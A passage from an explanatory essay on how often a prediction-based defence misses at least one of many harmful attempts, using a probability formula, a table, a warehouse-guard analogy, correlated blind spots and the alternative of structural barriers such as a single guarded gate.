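How much this matters depends on whether the predictor can afford to be wrong. Suppose it misses each harmful attempt with probability p, and the misses are independent. It catches one attempt with probability 1 − p and all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance of missing each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
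|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The hidden warehouse guard misses 10 per cent of intruders who follow their habits and 50 per cent of those who toss a coin. Even if the intruders follow their habits, at least one of ten attempts will probably succeed. To keep the chance of any miss in 1,000 attempts to 1 per cent, a predictor could miss only about one attempt in 100,000.

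A predictor that missed 1 per cent of offenders would be very useful to a shop, which can live with an occasional theft. It would be a poor defence against 100 people who were each trying to release a deadly virus, because there would be a 63 per cent chance that it missed at least one of them.

But misses may not be independent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the predictor has a blind spot hiding every attempt, and that it otherwise catches them all. The chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts is then 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if misses are independent. But if the blind spot exists, all 100 attempts succeed. The average number of misses is one whether or not they are independent.

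Guards at both doors don't rely on prediction, so an intruder gains nothing by choosing a door by coin toss. The formula still applies to the guards' own mistakes. If they let one intruder in 1,000 slip past, the chance of at least one break-in over 1,000 attempts is again 63 per cent.

Covering every option can also be worse than guessing if it spreads the defence too thinly, as it did with the missiles in Scriven's example. A warehouse with a thousand doors and only a few guards has the same problem.

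The owner could instead brick up most of the doors, or put a fence with a single gate around the building. One guard at the gate could then stop intruders without knowing which door they would have used, as long as none could climb the fence.
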